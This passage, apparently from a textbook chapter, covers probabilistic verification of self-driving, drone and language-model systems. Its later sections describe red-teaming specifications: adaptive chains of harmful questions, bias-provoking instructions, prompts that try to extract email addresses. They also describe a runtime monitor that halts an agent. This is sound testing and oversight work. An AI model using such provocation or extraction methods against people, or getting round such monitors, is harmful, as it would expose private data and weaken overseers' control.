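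| Bayesian optimisation | Where a statistical model of the score predicts a low or very uncertain value |

The Clopper–Pearson formula applies only to runs from the random sampler, because Halton points are not random and the last three samplers choose each point based on earlier results.

### The 2020 study of TaxiNet

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, apply this loop to TaxiNet, the Boeing system from the Markov chain example. Boeing did not initially tell the Berkeley researchers which pictures it had used for training, so they could not know where the gaps in the training data were.

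Their Scenic program had six features: the aircraft's sideways position, its distance along the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line, up to 2,000 metres down the runway and up to 30 degrees off course, at any time between 6 am and 6 pm. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the pictures and moved the aircraft for 30 seconds. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first 10 seconds and then stay that close.

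In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. Because the runs were random, they also give an upper bound of about 46% on the probability of a violation, at 95% confidence. But most of the program's distributions are uniform, so this is not an estimate of the probability at a real airport.

Fremont and colleagues then plotted the scores against each feature. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and veered off the runway around 1,450 metres, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, although the pictures were bright. They suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off, the fluctuations disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position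 and heading, every failing run they repeated met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller.

Retraining gave these results:

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the crossing and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

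The last network did better near the crossing but worse than the other retrained networks along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, adding pictures of the crossing to an existing training set lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%.

The researchers also ran the cross-entropy sampler on a retrained network for about 1,200 runs. By the end, it placed 79% of starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, compared with 10% in the original program. Concentrating starts in this range is useful for collecting training pictures, but the share of failures among these runs depends on how far the sampler has moved, not on how often an aircraft starts there.

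### Three collision rates for one truck

An experiment on a commercial self-driving truck makes the same point more sharply. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated another vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They chose the noise in three ways:

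- Plain sampling from the noise model produced no collision in 2,000 runs.
- Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find likely noise that causes a collision, produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs.
- Diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the noise that brought the vehicles closest together, produced nine collisions in 300 runs, or about 3%.

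Only the first result supports a bound on the collision probability, of at most 0.35% at 99.9% confidence. The other two rates measure how often the searches produced collisions. The searches are still useful to the truck's developers, because plain sampling found no collisions for them to fix. Adaptive stress testing needed less computation than the diffusion method, but its collisions tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion method found more varied and more likely collisions. In five of its nine collisions, the truck could still have braked in time, so Warner and colleagues attribute those five to the planner.

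The 2,000 plain runs took 26 hours. At that pace, 6.9 million runs would take about ten years on one machine and cost roughly $110,000 at the quoted price of $1.20 an hour. A company could spread the runs over many machines, but would have to repeat them for every new version of the software.

### Reweighting the runs

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The engineer draws runs from a changed distribution *q* instead of the program's own distribution *p*, and counts each failing run with the weight p(run)/q(run). The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs, including the safe ones. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, show that the physics and the system's own behaviour cancel in this fraction.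 Only the probabilities of the changed random draws remain, so the simulator and the network can stay a black box. (If a Scenic program contains a `require` line, *p* and *q* may reject different shares of scenes, and the weights must correct for that as well.)

Suppose glare occurs in 1 of 1,000 drives, and the car fails in 20% of drives with glare and in no others. The failure probability is 0.0002, so 1,000 plain runs would most likely contain no failure. The engineer instead simulates glare in half of the runs and gives each run with glare the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Of 1,000 runs, about 500 have glare and about 100 of those fail, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002. Its typical error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need about 550,000 runs for the same precision.

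Now suppose the car also fails in 1 of 2,000 drives without glare, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure probability is then 0.0007. There is a 78% chance that none of the 500 runs without glare fails, in which case the estimate stays near 0.0002 and the results give no sign that it is wrong. Otherwise, each failure without glare has a weight of about 2 and adds 0.002 to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, but it is usually much too low and occasionally much too high.

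The weights become far more extreme when an automatic search chooses *q*. The cross-entropy sampler in the TaxiNet study placed about 1% of starts in parts of the runway that receive 70% in the original program. A failure there would have a weight of about 70, compared with 0.13 for one near the crossing.

Delecki and colleagues measured how missing one kind of failure affects the estimated failure probability, using a simulated pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right. The cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten trials, its estimates were on average 54% too low but varied by only about five percentage points, so agreement between repeated trials is not evidence that the estimate is right.

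### What a guarantee costs

The Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't apply to weighted runs, because each run contributes a weight rather than just 0 or 1. Textbook intervals are not a reliable substitute. Budde and colleagues found that one such 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time on a model whose average depended on a rare run with a large value.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a valid bound. They draw a share α of the runs from a distribution concentrated on suspected failures and the rest from the original distribution, so that no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then at most

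estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where *N* is the number of runs and *V* is the sample variance of their contributions.

In the first glare example, with 1,000 runs and 99.9% confidence, the three terms are about 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0355. The bound is 3.6%, five times as high as the limit from 1,000 plain runs without a failure. Almost all of the bound comes from the last term, which allows for failures that the runs missed. Even if W were 1, its smallest possible value, this term alone would stay above one in a million until *N* reached 17.7 million.

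A better formula could lower that number, but not by much. Importance sampling makes some conditions more common and therefore others less common, and a black box might fail under exactly those others. Ruling out such failures takes at least as many runs as plain sampling. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed for a guaranteed result only if the engineer knows something about where failures can't occur, for example from a proof.

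It does help narrow the bound when the failure probability is not so small. Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 0.0137. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, their bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for plain sampling.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

Splitting leaves the distribution unchanged and restarts promising runs partway through. The engineer sets intermediate levels, for example distances of 20, 15 and 10 metres on the way to a violation at 5 metres. Whenever a run reaches the next level, the simulator saves its state and starts several new runs from there. *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* gives the failure probability as the product of the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before.

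 That 2026 paper uses the formula for rare reactions, but it holds for cars too.

With five levels, each reached from the previous one with probability 0.1, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the engineer starts 1,000 runs at each stage, about 100 of them reach the next level. In the ideal case, where all runs that reach a level have the same chance of reaching the next, these 5,000 partial runs estimate the failure probability with a typical relative error of about 21%. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million complete runs to achieve the same error.

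*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes fixed levels from adaptive ones, which the algorithm sets during the simulation by keeping a certain share of the runs, those that have advanced furthest. Both versions need a simulator that can save and restore its complete state. They also need a score that measures progress towards the failure, as *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) explains in an application to financial risks.

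The main weakness of splitting is that it depends on the choice of score. Distance works well when runs become dangerous gradually, but badly when the danger comes from glare that occurs in 1 of 1,000 drives. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 runs contain no glare, and restarting them cannot add any. Splitting also needs randomness during the run. The Scenic braking program makes nearly all its random draws at the start, so a restarted run would mostly repeat the original. Runs that share an ancestor are also not independent, so the Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply to their count.

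### Recent results for driving and flight

The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, from a 2025 comparison of verification tools, includes a benchmark in which automated vehicles change lanes.

In that report, splitting gives a collision probability on the order of one in ten million, while plain simulation gives zero. The splitting estimate has no guarantee, but it is more informative than zero.

Delecki and colleagues tested their own form of importance sampling on four simulated systems. A small neural network takes the current state as input and outputs the distribution of the next disturbance, and training shifts that distribution towards disturbances that lead to failure. On the pendulum, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it found falls in both directions. The table gives the average size of the error over ten trials of 50,000 samples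 each.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The reference values come from 10 million plain simulation runs. For the pendulum, these runs contain only about 200 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about 7%, and the test cannot resolve an error smaller than the 6% observed. None of the four systems had a network processing camera images in its control loop, and the aircraft test assumed perfect perception.

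*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) combines the search for failures with the estimation of their rate. The researchers, at the self-driving car company Waymo, started from 44,911 recorded stretches of driving and fitted a statistical model that predicts how well the driving software will do on each stretch and how uncertain that prediction is. Their method simulates the stretches that would most reduce the uncertainty about the overall failure rate, and uses less accurate simulators that need less computation where these are informative enough. It found ten times as many problems as plain or importance sampling. The variance of its rate estimates was 15 times smaller than with plain sampling and 6 times smaller than with importance sampling.

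This result is closer to industrial practice than the others, but a small variance does not provide a bound, as the pendulum example showed. The rate also applies only to the recorded stretches, whereas a probabilistic program could include situations that Waymo's cars never recorded.

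## Combining proofs, tests and assumptions into one bound

Simulation treats the car as a black box, so it doesn't use what engineers already know about the parts. A manufacturer may guarantee the accuracy of its radar in certain conditions, and a few lines of braking code may be simple enough to prove correct. Compositional verification analyses each part with whatever method suits it and derives a result for the whole car. It also saves work after a change. If developers retrain the camera network, they repeat only the analysis that depends on the camera.

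Vin and colleagues built ScenicProver to combine proofs, tests and assumptions into one bound for systems in a Scenic environment. The first version, released in November 2025, included a case study on emergency braking, and a 2026 revision added one on a drone.

### Contracts

A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. In the braking study, the radar's contract assumes that the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide and guarantees a distance reading within 0.1 metres of the true distance. ScenicProver's contracts use temporal logic and can compare values from one time step to the next.

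A run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails, so a run that breaks the assumption counts as a success. The contract on the whole car guarantees a distance of more than 5 metres, but assumes that the car starts from rest at a safe distance and that the car ahead never brakes harder than a fixed limit. If the car ahead hits a wall and stops faster than that limit allows, the run satisfies the contract even if the car behind gets too close. To bound the probability of getting too close, an engineer has to add the probability that the contract is violated and the probability that an assumption fails.

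Several operators turn contracts into new ones. All but the last come from earlier contract theory:

| Operator | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Refinement | A check that one contract is at least as strict as another: it assumes no more and guarantees no less |
| Composition | The contract of a system built from two components |
| Conjunction | One contract for a component, with each guarantee under its own assumption |
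| Strong merge | One contract that needs both assumptions and gives both guarantees |
| Quotient | The contract that a missing component must meet for the whole system to meet a given one |
| Weak merge | One contract that needs either assumption and gives at least one of the guarantees |

Written out in full, these operations produce long formulas. Composing a contract (*A*, *G*) with a contract (*A*′, *G*′) gives the assumption

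(A and A′) or (A and not G) or (A′ and not G′).

The last two terms cover cases in which a component violates its guarantee. The formula grows with each further operation and includes internal signals that the user of the finished system never sees.

The tool Pacti (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) keeps contracts short by removing internal signals. Suppose a controller works for distance estimates of up to 60 metres, and the sensor's error is at most 0.1 metres. Pacti can replace the assumption about the estimate with the assumption that the true distance is at most 59.9 metres. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because the controller would still work at 60 metres if the sensor read low, but it is valid and easy to read. Pacti does not compose two components if each drives inputs that the other makes assumptions about, which rules out circular arguments.

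Pacti's first version handled linear inequalities. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies Pacti to a spacecraft rendezvous and an aircraft's thermal management system. ScenicProver uses Pacti for the operations Pacti can compute, and the user must supply a proof for the others.

### Three sources of evidence

Each piece of evidence in ScenicProver gives a lower bound *p* on the probability that a contract holds and a confidence *c* in that bound.

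The first source is simulation, with the Clopper–Pearson limit as *p*. All runs are finite, so "always" means until the simulation ends.

The second is a proof in Lean 4, a proof assistant in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks every step. A proof gives *p* = 1 and *c* = 1. It covers every run, so it holds however the open choices in the environment turn out. But ScenicProver can translate only loop-free code with arithmetic, minimum, maximum and rounding into Lean, so it cannot translate a neural network. Even the braking example needs non-linear arithmetic, for which no algorithm can decide every case, so Vin and colleagues chose a tool that accepts proofs written by people.

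The third is an assumption, for which the user simply states *p* and *c*. The figures might come from a sensor's data sheet or from tests on a track. An assumption can also be a placeholder until somebody collects the evidence.

### Adding up the failures

Suppose tests show that the perception system works in at least 92.55% of runs, with 99.9% confidence, and the engineer assumes that the brakes work in at least 99% of runs, also with 99.9% confidence. ScenicProver combines the two by this rule:

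p = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and c = c₁ × c₂.

Perception fails in at most 7.45% of runs and the brakes in at most 1%, so one or both fail in at most 8.45%. Both therefore work in at least 91.55% of runs, with 99.8% confidence. This bound holds even if the two tend to fail together, for example in heavy rain.

Multiplying the confidences requires independence, and Vin and colleagues assume that all evidence is independent. Two contracts tested on the same simulated runs would violate this assumption. Adding the error probabilities instead is always valid, and 0.1% + 0.1% also leaves 99.8% confidence. A fault shared by the tests is a more serious problem. If the simulator renders rain wrongly, every test in rain is wrong, and the stated confidences do not account for this.

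Strict requirements remain hard to meet under this rule. If ten components each rely on tests, and the system may fail at most once in a million runs, an even split allows each component one failure in ten million. Showing this at 99.9% confidence takes 69 million test runs per component without a failure. Composition avoids this testing only where proofs replace tests.

Probabilistic contracts predate ScenicProver. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, let some inputs be random and leave others as open choices, much as an MDP does. They showed that reliability can still be analyzed part by part. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) expresses contracts in a temporal logic for random signals. According to Vin and colleagues, recent theories by Hampus and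 Nyberg (2024) and Blohm and colleagues (2025) extend contracts to probabilities much as ScenicProver does. Those theories focus on the abstract rules, whereas ScenicProver also includes ways to obtain the evidence.

### Testing only what the proof leaves open

Often a proof covers a component only in some conditions. The weak merge, which Vin and colleagues introduced, combines such a proof with tests of the remaining conditions. If the first contract holds with probability *p*₁ where its assumption is met, and the second with probability *p*₂ elsewhere, then

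p = p₁ × s + p₂ × (1 − s),

where *s* is the share of runs that meet the first assumption. A strong merge would be useless here. If one contract assumes dry weather and the other assumes rain, it would apply only when the weather is both.

In practice *s* may be unknown, so ScenicProver instead draws scenes from the program and counts how many pass. If the proof covers a scene, the tool records a pass without simulating it. Otherwise, it simulates the scene.

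Suppose the proof covers 53% of scenes. To simulate 1,000 runs, ScenicProver must draw about 2,130 scenes (1,000 / 0.47). If all 1,000 simulations are clean, counting the proven scenes as passes gives 2,130 passes out of 2,130. At 99.9% confidence, the upper limit on the failure probability drops from 0.69% to 0.32%. The weighted formula gives the same answer, because a limit of 0.69% on 47% of the scenes contributes 0.47 × 0.69% = 0.32%.

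How far the limit falls depends entirely on the share of scenes that the proof covers. Proving half of them safe halves the limit, and cutting it to a tenth requires proving 90% safe.

The method has two conditions. The starting scene has to show which contract applies, so if rain can begin halfway through a drive, the tool can't skip the simulation. The two guarantees should also match, because if the proof guarantees 5 metres in dry weather and the tests check for 3 metres in rain, the merged contract guarantees only 3 metres.

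### The emergency braking study

The simulated car has a radar, a laser and a camera, and a filter passes on the median of their three distance readings. A safety filter in the controller brakes fully if that distance is too short. The argument for the whole car rests on these pieces of evidence:

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Within 0.1 m, if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed |
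| Laser | Within 0.1 m, if there is no rain or snow | Assumed |
| Median filter | Returns the median | Lean proof |
| Perception in all other conditions | Within 0.1 m | Simulation |
| Speedometer | Exact speed | Assumed |
| Safety filter | Full braking below the danger distance | Lean proof |
| Brakes | A fixed loss of speed per time step | Assumed, 99% |

The camera has no contract of its own. When the car ahead is wide and the air is clear, the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance. The median of the three readings can't fall outside the range of those two, so it is also within 0.1 metres, however badly the camera performs. This argument covers 35% of scenes, and ScenicProver used its whole testing budget on the other 65%.

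After eight hours of testing, the combined method showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%. Without the proof for wide cars in clear air, eight hours of testing gave a bound of 91.55%. The combined method had already reached 93.27% after 15 minutes. The tests behind the 91.55% bound covered only the perception system, and both results used the same assumed 99% for the brakes, although Vin and colleagues describe the 91.55% as the result of testing the whole system.

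ScenicProver writes out the complete reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, of the kind regulators ask for. The assurance case is a text tree that starts with the claim about the car and shows the rule that produced each step, down to the proofs, assumptions and tests. For the tests, it lists the number of runs, the computing time and an identifier for the Scenic program. A regulator can find every line marked "Assumed" and ask for the data behind it.

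Readers can also check the comparison using the published trees, but the counts are hard to reconcile. Both results concern the same car, so with unlimited testing they should settle at the same value. The baseline tests found perception errors in 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1%), while the combined method found 197 errors in what counts as 5,519 runs (3.6%). At the lower rate, the baseline should have found about 130 errors, and chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 90.

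Either the simulated radar and laser sometimes break the guarantees that the proof assumes, or the two sets of tests differed in some other way. In the first case, 94.59% isn't a valid bound even for the simulator. If the error rate had been 3.6% in both sets of tests, the proof would have raised the bound by only about 0.2 percentage points, because having 35% fewer scenes to test can only narrow the statistical margin. The three-point improvement is therefore weak evidence for the method.

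The bound is also pessimistic because it counts a whole run as a failure if even one distance reading is off by more than 0.1 metres, which violates the perception contract. Most such errors probably do no harm, like many of the missed detections in the experiments by Dreossi and colleagues.

### The drone study

The second system is a quadrotor, simulated in AirSim, that flies along a wall in wind. It must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor. It must also move closer whenever it is far enough away, so that it cannot meet the first requirement by simply staying away.

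The drone estimates its position from satellite navigation and visual odometry, which infers movement from successive camera images. Each is accurate to 0.3 metres in its rated conditions, which are good reception for satellite navigation and horizontal wind of at most 6 metres per second for visual odometry. With poor reception, a satellite reading can be off by up to 1.5 metres. A median filter combines the two current readings with its own previous output, so a single bad reading has little effect.

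Vin and colleagues assumed the contracts for the sensors and for the drone's response to commands, which an engineer might establish in a wind tunnel. An AI coding tool wrote the Lean proofs for the other parts within minutes. This removes much of the work of writing proofs, and Lean, like Caesar, rejects faulty ones. A person still has to read the contracts, however, because Lean can't check whether they state the right requirements.

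All the rated conditions hold in 53% of scenes, and the proof covers these. Eight hours of testing gave the following results at 99.9% confidence:

| | Testing the whole drone | Proof plus testing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Runs counted | 1,752 | 3,718 |
| Lower limit on success | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Upper limit on failure | 0.39% | 0.19% |

This comparison is more convincing than the first because the baseline tests the whole drone and the counts agree. The gain is also as expected, since doubling the number of counted runs halves the bound on the failure probability.

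The bound depends on the assumed contracts always holding. If they failed in just 0.2% of the scenes that the proof covers, the lower limit would drop to about 99.7%, erasing half of the gain. Manufacturers rarely promise that a sensor never exceeds its stated error, so the probability assigned to an assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the test results.

Neither study tests a trained perception network. The car's simulated camera returns the true distance plus a little random noise, and the drone's visual odometry returns the true position plus errors that grow with the wind. ScenicProver itself can use realistic sensors from any simulator that works with Scenic, but the studies don't show how strong a bound it would give with a trained network, whose errors may last for a whole drive. Vin and colleagues also state that their bounds hold only for the simulated system.

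### Contracts for the perception network

A fixed tolerance of 0.1 metres is a crude contract for a network, because the same error can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) derives the tolerance from how much error the rest of the system can handle.

Verification starts with a proof that the system is safe under perfect perception. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A perception contract is a set of pairs, each a true state and an estimate of it, for which the system still preserves the invariant when it acts on the estimate.

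For example, suppose a car must stay within 1.5 metres of the centre of its lane, and at each step it moves half a metre towards the estimated centre. If it is at most 1 metre from the true centre, even a move in the wrong direction keeps it within the limit, so the contract allows any estimate. Farther out, the estimate must put the car on the correct side of the centre. A network that often confuses left and right near the middle of the lane can therefore satisfy the contract despite a high error rate.

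The invariant must allow for some error. If it required the car to get closer to the centre at every step, no real network could satisfy it, because a car almost exactly in the middle may appear to be on either side. Astorga and colleagues therefore require this only when the car is far enough from the centre.

Real contracts are too intricate to write by hand, so a program searches for them by inductive synthesis, the same method used for supermartingales. The engineer first runs the network on labelled images and records each true state with the network's estimate of it. Each candidate contract is a decision tree that allows all these pairs, and the checker looks for another pair that the tree allows but would break the invariant.

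Astorga and colleagues did this for a lane-keeping vehicle and for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, both with real neural networks. One branch of a learned contract requires the sum of the true and estimated headings to be less than 0.132, a condition that a person would be unlikely to write by hand.

Under the resulting theorem, the system is safe if the model of the environment includes everything the real environment does, and if the network satisfies the contract in every state the system can reach. An engineer can't prove the second condition without a formula for the camera's pictures, but can test it on labelled pictures or on a track with instruments that measure the car's real position. Such a test is stricter than checking whether the car stays in its lane, because an estimate that satisfies the contract would also have been safe at other speeds or on a wet road.

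Later papers look for the conditions under which a contract holds. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, and identified conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the system unsafe. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from keeping a system within limits to making it settle at its target.

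Perception contracts specify which errors are tolerable, but not how often the network makes intolerable ones. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024) works in the opposite direction, using the network's estimate to compute a set of states that contains the true state with high probability. The controller can then choose an action that is safe for every state in the set.

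ScenicProver could supply the missing frequency another way. An engineer could replace the 0.1-metre tolerance with a perception contract, connect the real network to a simulator's camera, and count the runs in which every estimate satisfies the contract. A proof would cover the controller and the car's motion, and errors that the car can tolerate would no longer count as failures.

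## Verifying language-model systems with programs that generate prompts

A language model reads text, so a program that describes its environment has to produce text. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' emails. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery, and the requirement is that the assistant never promises one after that. This program generates and checks one test case, with invented numbers:

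```
1  item := pick(catalogue)
2  days := uniform(1, 60)
3  pushy := flip(0.2)
4  aside := pick(unrelated_sentences)
5  lookup_ok := flip(0.95)
6  email := template(item, days, pushy, aside)
7  record := order(item, days) if lookup_ok else "not available"
8  reply := assistant(email, record)
9  return days > 30 and promises_refund(reply)
```

Lines 1 to 5 draw a point in the semantic feature space: the topic of the email, the decisive fact, the customer's intent, a distractor, and the state of the tool that looks up orders. Line 6, the renderer, either fills in a template such as "My {item} arrived {days} days ago and I want my money back" or uses a second language model to write the email from the same facts. Together, these lines define a distribution over prompts.

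Line 9 calls a judge, which decides whether the reply promises a refund. The judge can be a search for certain words, a trained classifier or another language model. The judge does not have to determine whether a refund is due, because the program drew the number of days itself.

Guaranteed bounds are not feasible for language-model systems. The provers described earlier work poorly on networks of a few thousand neurons, while language models have billions of parameters, which many vendors keep secret. The remaining option is to sample and apply the binomial bound. If 1,000 test emails produce no violations, the violation rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence.

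### How Lumos computes a certificate

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) introduced a probabilistic language for programs of this kind. Earlier certifiers each covered a single property, such as bias (Chaudhary et al., 2024), reading comprehension (Chaudhary et al., 2025), harmful replies in long conversations (Wang et al., 2025) or an agent's choice of tools (Yeon et al., 2025). Each specification was tied to its own property, so even a small change could mean reformulating it.

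A Lumos program starts from a fixed graph whose nodes and links carry text. For medical questions, the graph is PrimeKG, which has over 100,000 nodes, such as drugs and diseases, and about four million links, such as "treats". The program then works in four steps:

1. It samples a subgraph. It draws a drug, then a disease that the drug treats, then a second disease for which the drug is dangerous. The programmer gives each candidate a weight, and Lumos rescales the weights to sum to one.
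2. It turns the subgraph into a prompt by inserting the names of the two diseases into a template that asks for the drug. The program adds a long passage of background text and several possible answers.
3. It sends the prompt to the model, and a judge compares the reply with the drug drawn in step 1.
4. Lumos repeats the first three steps a fixed number of times and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of correct answers.

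The interval is valid only if the runs are independent and identically distributed. The judge and any other outside tools must therefore keep no memory between runs and must not change during the test. If the judge is a language model, it needs a fresh session for every reply, and a vendor update during the test would invalidate the count.

The same steps can express different properties. To test for bias, the program sends the model two prompts that differ only in whether an engineer is male or female, both preceded by the same random instructions designed to provoke a biased answer. To test conversations, the program uses a graph whose nodes are harmful questions and whose links join questions with similar meanings. It follows links through three different questions and asks them in turn, and the run passes only if the judge finds all three replies safe. In an adaptive version, the next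 question depends on the last reply. If the model refuses, the program moves to a question less similar to the harmful goal; otherwise, it moves to a more similar one.

### Driving questions in the rain

Chaudhary and colleagues also wrote new specifications for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The graph contains the car, the weather, and either a barrier or nothing ahead. Scenic and the CARLA simulator turn the sampled subgraph into a picture. The researchers tested Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, two small models from 2023 and 2024, and report using 200 samples per specification. The table gives 95% intervals for the rate of correct answers.

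| Question | Correct answer | Model | Clear noon | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Always yes | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Yes if there is a barrier | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Always no | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

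Chaudhary and colleagues present the 3–10% as a critical safety failure. But in the example they print, Qwen2-VL's answer advises against the turn because visibility is poor. That answer is over-cautious and wrong by the specification, but would not cause a crash. Llava's result on stopping in clear weather is more worrying, because a coin flip would be right more often. In one case, its output described the road as clear although a barrier was in plain view. However, the interval does not separate missed barriers from needless stops, so it doesn't bound the rate of missed barriers, the more dangerous error.

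The sample count is also doubtful. The reported accuracy for Qwen2-VL on right turns in clear weather is 83.2%, but 166 correct answers out of 200 would be 83.0%, and 167 would be 83.5%. With 250 samples, 208 correct answers give exactly 83.2%, and the published interval is also consistent with 250 samples. The difference is too small to change any of the conclusions.

### All possible replies to a prompt

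A language model can give many replies to the same prompt, but the driving test checks only one. Beaver, a separate verifier, calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt contains no private data. Lumos can sample prompts, call Beaver on each, and combine the results into a statistical bound over the distribution of prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues did this for ten specifications based on emails from the company Enron, using 50 prompts for each that tried to make the model reveal an email address. For Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of keeping the address private averaged 52% and 76%, so the model reveals the address at least 24% of the time on average. For Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the bounds averaged 39% and 90%. Each of the ten intervals has 95% confidence on its own,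 but the averages do not necessarily have 95% confidence.

When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one reply per prompt, the interval was 94–99% for both models. They attribute the gap to the models' default settings for choosing words, which affect the sampled replies but not Beaver's calculation. An engineer who always deploys the model with those settings needs the interval from sampling, but Beaver's is safer if users can change the settings.

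### Programs that improve answers

A probabilistic program can also contain the language model in order to get better answers. In *PPDL*, Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026) write a workflow of model and tool calls as a probabilistic program, in which each model call is a random draw. A `factor` statement raises or lowers a run's weight according to how well the run meets a condition, so it works like a softer `observe`. PPDL starts several runs at once and returns a weighted list of their results.

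In one example, the task is to write a function for a sequence of numbers. Of five runs, three produced the same wrong formula, one produced another wrong formula, and one produced the correct one. A majority vote would have picked a wrong formula. Two checks, one by the language model on its own plan and one by a tool that looks for coding errors, gave the correct run 99.988% of the total weight.

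The figure of 99.988% is one run's share of the total weight of five runs, and the weights come from checks that can be wrong, so it is not the probability that the function is correct. Mandel and colleagues avoid the common term "verifiers" for such checks because it suggests that they are sound. In their benchmarks, weighting five runs raised the accuracy of granite4-small on school mathematics from 83.8% to 93.7%, but lowered that of gpt-oss-20b on a programming benchmark from 20.8% to 8.0%.

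The checks are much more reliable when the task is to write a formal proof, because a proof assistant can verify the result. With a fixed budget of text per problem, a single chain of attempts solved about 73 of 244 problems. Forty parallel runs, with weak ones restarted from the state of stronger ones, solved 95.

*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) gets extra answers from a single model call. For example, if the model writes `0 + 2` where `2 + 2` is correct, the method replaces the 0 with a random draw, using the probabilities the model gave each digit. Sampling the resulting probabilistic program takes much less computation than calling the model again. But the samples follow the model's distribution only if the later text does not depend on the replaced digit, so counting failures among them would not give a valid bound on the model's failure rate.

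### Markov chains from an agent's recorded runs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and reacting to the results. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes two ways to obtain a finite model of an agent. An engineer can write the finite model in advance and treat the language model as an unresolved choice. This approach covers everything the agent might do, but is usually pessimistic. The engineer can also build the finite model from recorded runs of the agent.

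*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach for a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts the transitions between combinations of these facts. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next 31 times, a probability of about 17%. *ProbGuard* adds one to the count of every physically possible transition so that unobserved ones do not get probability zero.

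PRISM then computes the probability of staying safe from each state. While the agent works, a monitor looks up this probability and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. It either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The first two columns of results come from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, and the last two follow from the first two by division:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Reduction in unsafe runs | Reduction in completed tasks |
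|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
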